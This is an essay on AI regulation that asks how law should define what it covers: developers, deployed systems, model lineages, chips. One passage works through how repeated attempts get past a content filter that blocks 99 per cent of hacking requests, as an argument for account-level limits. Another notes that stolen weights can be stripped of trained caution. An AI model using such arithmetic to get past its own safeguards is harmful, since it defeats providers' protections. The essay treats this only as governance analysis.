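*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could base the threshold on compute spending instead.

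Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument concerns the difficulty of deciding what counts as a new model. If a law requires a disclosure for each new model, someone has to decide whether one that has been fine-tuned, merged or given new tools qualifies. A strict definition would require paperwork for every tweak, while a loose one could miss an important change. They propose instead that the developer report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether or not it called that decision a release or an update. They write that under this scheme "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

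A rule for developers can also address dangers that don't come from any particular model, which a rule about weights would miss. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security systems.

Large companies could try to avoid regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to small developers with models behind the frontier, but maintain that the largest developers will still need rules of their own.

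Their comparison with other industries reveals a further difficulty for export control. They liken AI to banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast it with medicines, where what the maker does later doesn't usually make a pill already sold riskier. A hosted model is like the bank's product, because its provider can monitor users and repair safeguards. A file of weights sent to Brazil is more like the pill. Good governance in San Francisco can't change the file after it leaves, and a thief who forwards it isn't a developer. A licence requirement for everything a covered developer sends abroad would avoid defining "model", but it would treat Kestrel and a small speech-recognition program alike. Exempting the small program would again require a definition.

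The state laws partly follow this approach. California, New York and Illinois still use training compute to decide who is a frontier developer, but they add a revenue test for the heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a model-based trigger with duties covering the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step, and much of California's law fits that description. Large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights and how they assess risks from using models internally, and both duties apply before a model is released. But the requirement to produce a transparency report still depends on whether a model is new or substantially modified.

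A laboratory with no product to sell could train a frontier model and avoid the duties that depend on revenue, while a test of research spending might cover it. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, for instance, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product.

Another proposal, described in Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory body whose rules legally bind every frontier developer. A government supervisor and then the federal courts would hear appeals. The body's rules could change faster than a statute, but someone would still have to define "frontier developer."

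### The deployed system

People use a model through a system that includes its instructions, tools, output filters and rules for opening an account. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that the danger often doesn't lie in the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a provider that sees one new account send ten thousand such emails may be able to.

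Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear case for regulating something other than the weights, since they had the same weights but different safeguards and users. Reddie reports that when Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5, he cited the system's safeguards and its users, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners.

A rule for AI systems could require identity checks, monitoring and limits on particular functions. The International Center for Law & Economics favours focusing on these points, where people use AI, rather than on chips. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing capability thresholds guide developers' precautions but give little guidance on who may obtain the capability, and proposes sorting access into tiers. A rule for systems could also cover a hundred small models working together, which might be as dangerous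 as one large model even if each is far below any compute threshold.

A rule covering the whole system would have to tolerate some failures because, as Reddie says, no safeguard is perfect. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts to get help with hacking. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the provider closes the account after five blocked attempts, that chance is much lower even though the filter and the weights are the same, which is a good reason to assess the whole system.

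Systems change often, however, and if every new filter or edited instruction made a new system, Kestrel's developer would need a fresh approval several times a week. Since 2022, American law has let medical-device manufacturers ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without a new application. A licence for Kestrel could similarly let the developer strengthen its filters freely but require approval before it gave the model control of a web browser.

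The most serious objection is that a hosted service's safeguards don't apply to copied weights. A thief who copies Kestrel doesn't copy the account checks, and can remove any cautious behavior the developer trained into the weights. Supporters can answer that governments should regulate the hosted service as a system and also require the stored weights to be protected. That seems right, but it concedes that regulating the system can't replace regulating the weights.

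Rules about systems can also expand to cover every use. Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that context matters more than compute, since a small model in a sensitive setting can do harm. But Ball and Ramakrishnan show that a law about uses can apply very broadly. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm helped decide who saw the ad.

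### A family traced by descent

SB 1047 also contained one of the most detailed legal definitions of a family of models. Its final text defined "derivatives" of a covered model to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with modifications short of heavy fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million would have produced a new covered model. The bill would have covered a descendant of Kestrel either way, and the amount of fine-tuning would have determined who was responsible for it.

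Regulating models by descent is attractive because one decision about Kestrel would settle the status of its quantized copies, its adapters and any models merged from it, with no need to test each one. This approach also fits the concern that later developers may unknowingly inherit hidden flaws.

Biologists group organisms in a similar way. The philosopher David Hull argued in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) that a species is a lineage, so an animal belongs to it because of its ancestry, not its appearance. If a species dies out and evolution later produces identical animals, they belong to a new species. Applied to AI, this criterion excludes a model that a rival trained independently, even if its abilities exactly match Kestrel's. It also excludes a distilled student, unless the law counts learning from outputs as descent.

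A test based on descent can also cover too much. If an engineer cuts Kestrel down and retrains it to sort holiday photographs, the result is still a descendant. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder case of a developer who uses a covered model to discover a better architecture, then trains a small model with that architecture. The small model has none of the covered model's weights, but it might not exist without that model. If this counts as descent, and AI systems come to do much of a laboratory's research, nearly everything the laboratory makes will belong to one family.

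Plant breeders faced a similar problem when small changes to a protected variety could produce a legally new one. The 1991 text of the UPOV Convention, the main treaty on breeders' rights, extends protection to a variety that is "essentially derived" from the original, meaning that it comes predominantly from the original and keeps its essential characteristics. A rule for models could likewise require both descent and resemblance, which would exempt the photograph sorter but still cover the quantized copy. Officials would then need evidence of ancestry, which the tests described earlier could partly supply, and a test of the model's abilities. Breeders have argued since 1991 about how much resemblance is enough, so this wording wouldn't end disputes.

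### Chips and computing services

A government could stop trying to define models and instead control only the means of training and running them, as BIS now largely does through its November 2026 rule on data centres. Such a rule defines what it covers by processing power, customer and destination. Caputo (2025) explains that while progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could see which companies were scaling up by tracking their computing resources. Chips are also much easier to count than copies of weights.

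*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a similar attempt in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of supercomputers. In 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three more times in 2000, reaching 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The measure stayed in force until 2006, years after it had stopped being a good indicator of what a foreign buyer could do.

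Chip makers can also design chips to stay under the threshold. After BIS restricted Nvidia's best AI chips for China in October 2022, Nvidia made modified versions that complied, and BIS took a year to restrict those too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would control any further redesign "the very next day".

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that companies short of chips can adapt by using them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls can still delay China's progress and raise its costs. The two positions are compatible, because a shortage can slow down even a company that adapts to it, and a government can benefit from the delay if it uses the time.

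A rule that covers only chips would not stop Kestrel's developer from emailing the weights to a company that already owned eight suitable chips. FDD itself lists model know-how among the chokepoints to control, along with chips, networks and memory.

### Finding the unit or choosing it

These proposals could be read as competing answers to the question of what a model really is. Plato compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints, and some categories do seem to have natural boundaries. Chemists discovered, for example, that gold is the element with 79 protons. A law that defined gold as shiny yellow metal would cover brass, and the definition would be wrong even if legislators insisted on it.

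AI can be divided into several natural units, however. A file of weights is one, because it carries nearly everything needed to reproduce a model's behaviour. A lineage of models and a single conversation are others. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a chatbot's user is talking to. The model is a poor candidate, since it is holding thousands of other conversations at once. Export officials can't use an answer about conversations to decide which files need a licence.

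Philosophers use the term conceptual engineering for deliberately revising concepts so that they serve a purpose better. Rudolf Carnap described an early form of it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He thought a revised concept should stay fairly close to ordinary use, but should also be exact, fruitful and, where possible, simple. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists narrowed it because the animals left in the group had much more in common. Sally Haslanger, in *Gender and Race* (2000), put more weight on purpose, asking what we want a concept for and then which definition would serve that end.

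AI law may need several definitions of what it covers. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that policies with different aims merit different criteria for what they include. They give the example of algorithmic discrimination, which concerns its own set of systems and companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly matches measures to concerns. A cost threshold can spare small companies, a test of how well models find software flaws can identify those useful for cyberattacks, and a count of commercial users can show where many businesses depend on one model.

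Whether a modified copy counts as the same model also depends on the purpose, so two people can correctly give different answers. Suppose a hospital has checked that a model called Kestrel reads scans accurately, and its supplier then substitutes a 4-bit copy. The hospital should treat the copy as a new model until it has repeated the checks, because a small loss of accuracy could harm a patient. An export official should still treat it as the same model, because it would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service.

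Definitions chosen for a purpose are still not all equally good. A rule against dangerous models works only if the things it groups together are dangerous in similar ways, and a legislature can't make them so through its choice of definition. The natural divisions between things, or joints, therefore still limit which definitions a drafter can usefully choose.

### The costs of a chosen definition

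People can satisfy the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, which was technically allowed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret the definition, and reviewing the rule often. This helps, but an exporter needs to know before sending a file whether the rule covers it, and a court that stretches the definition to fit the rule's purpose makes that harder.

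Any precise definition can be gamed, even one that matches a real distinction, so gaming is a weak reason to search for the right unit to regulate. Conflict between rules is a better reason. The European definition of a general-purpose model, as Aspen Digital reproduces it, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California's law already applies while a developer is training a frontier model. An unreleased Kestrel could therefore create duties under California's law while falling outside the European definition. The Center for Data Innovation expects such definitions to diverge further, and wants Congress to have a federal testing centre write one based on what models can do.

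A single definition would make compliance cheaper but serve some purposes badly. For example, a definition built around cyberattacks would be a poor guide for the hospital. Conflicting definitions do the most damage when laws use the same word for the same purpose. The three state laws do this, but those states largely avoided conflicts by copying one another's text. Where the purposes differ, separate definitions may be worth the extra paperwork.

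The public can also lose track of what the law is about. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court held that tomatoes, though botanically fruits, were vegetables under a tariff law because that is what people who buy and sell them call them. An importer could have predicted the result from ordinary usage. "Frontier model" now has one definition in California, and the NSA uses a similar definition that is secret. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make a related complaint about the label "AI legislation", which the media apply to laws on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems.

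Drafters could reduce the confusion by avoiding "model" as a legal term and giving each regulated thing its own name, such as "controlled weights" for the files and "covered service" for hosted access. With these terms, Anthropic's customers would have known in June 2026 that they could keep using Fable 5 if the restriction was on "controlled weights", but might not be able to if it was on a "covered service". Readers would still need a glossary to find out exactly which weights and services the government meant.
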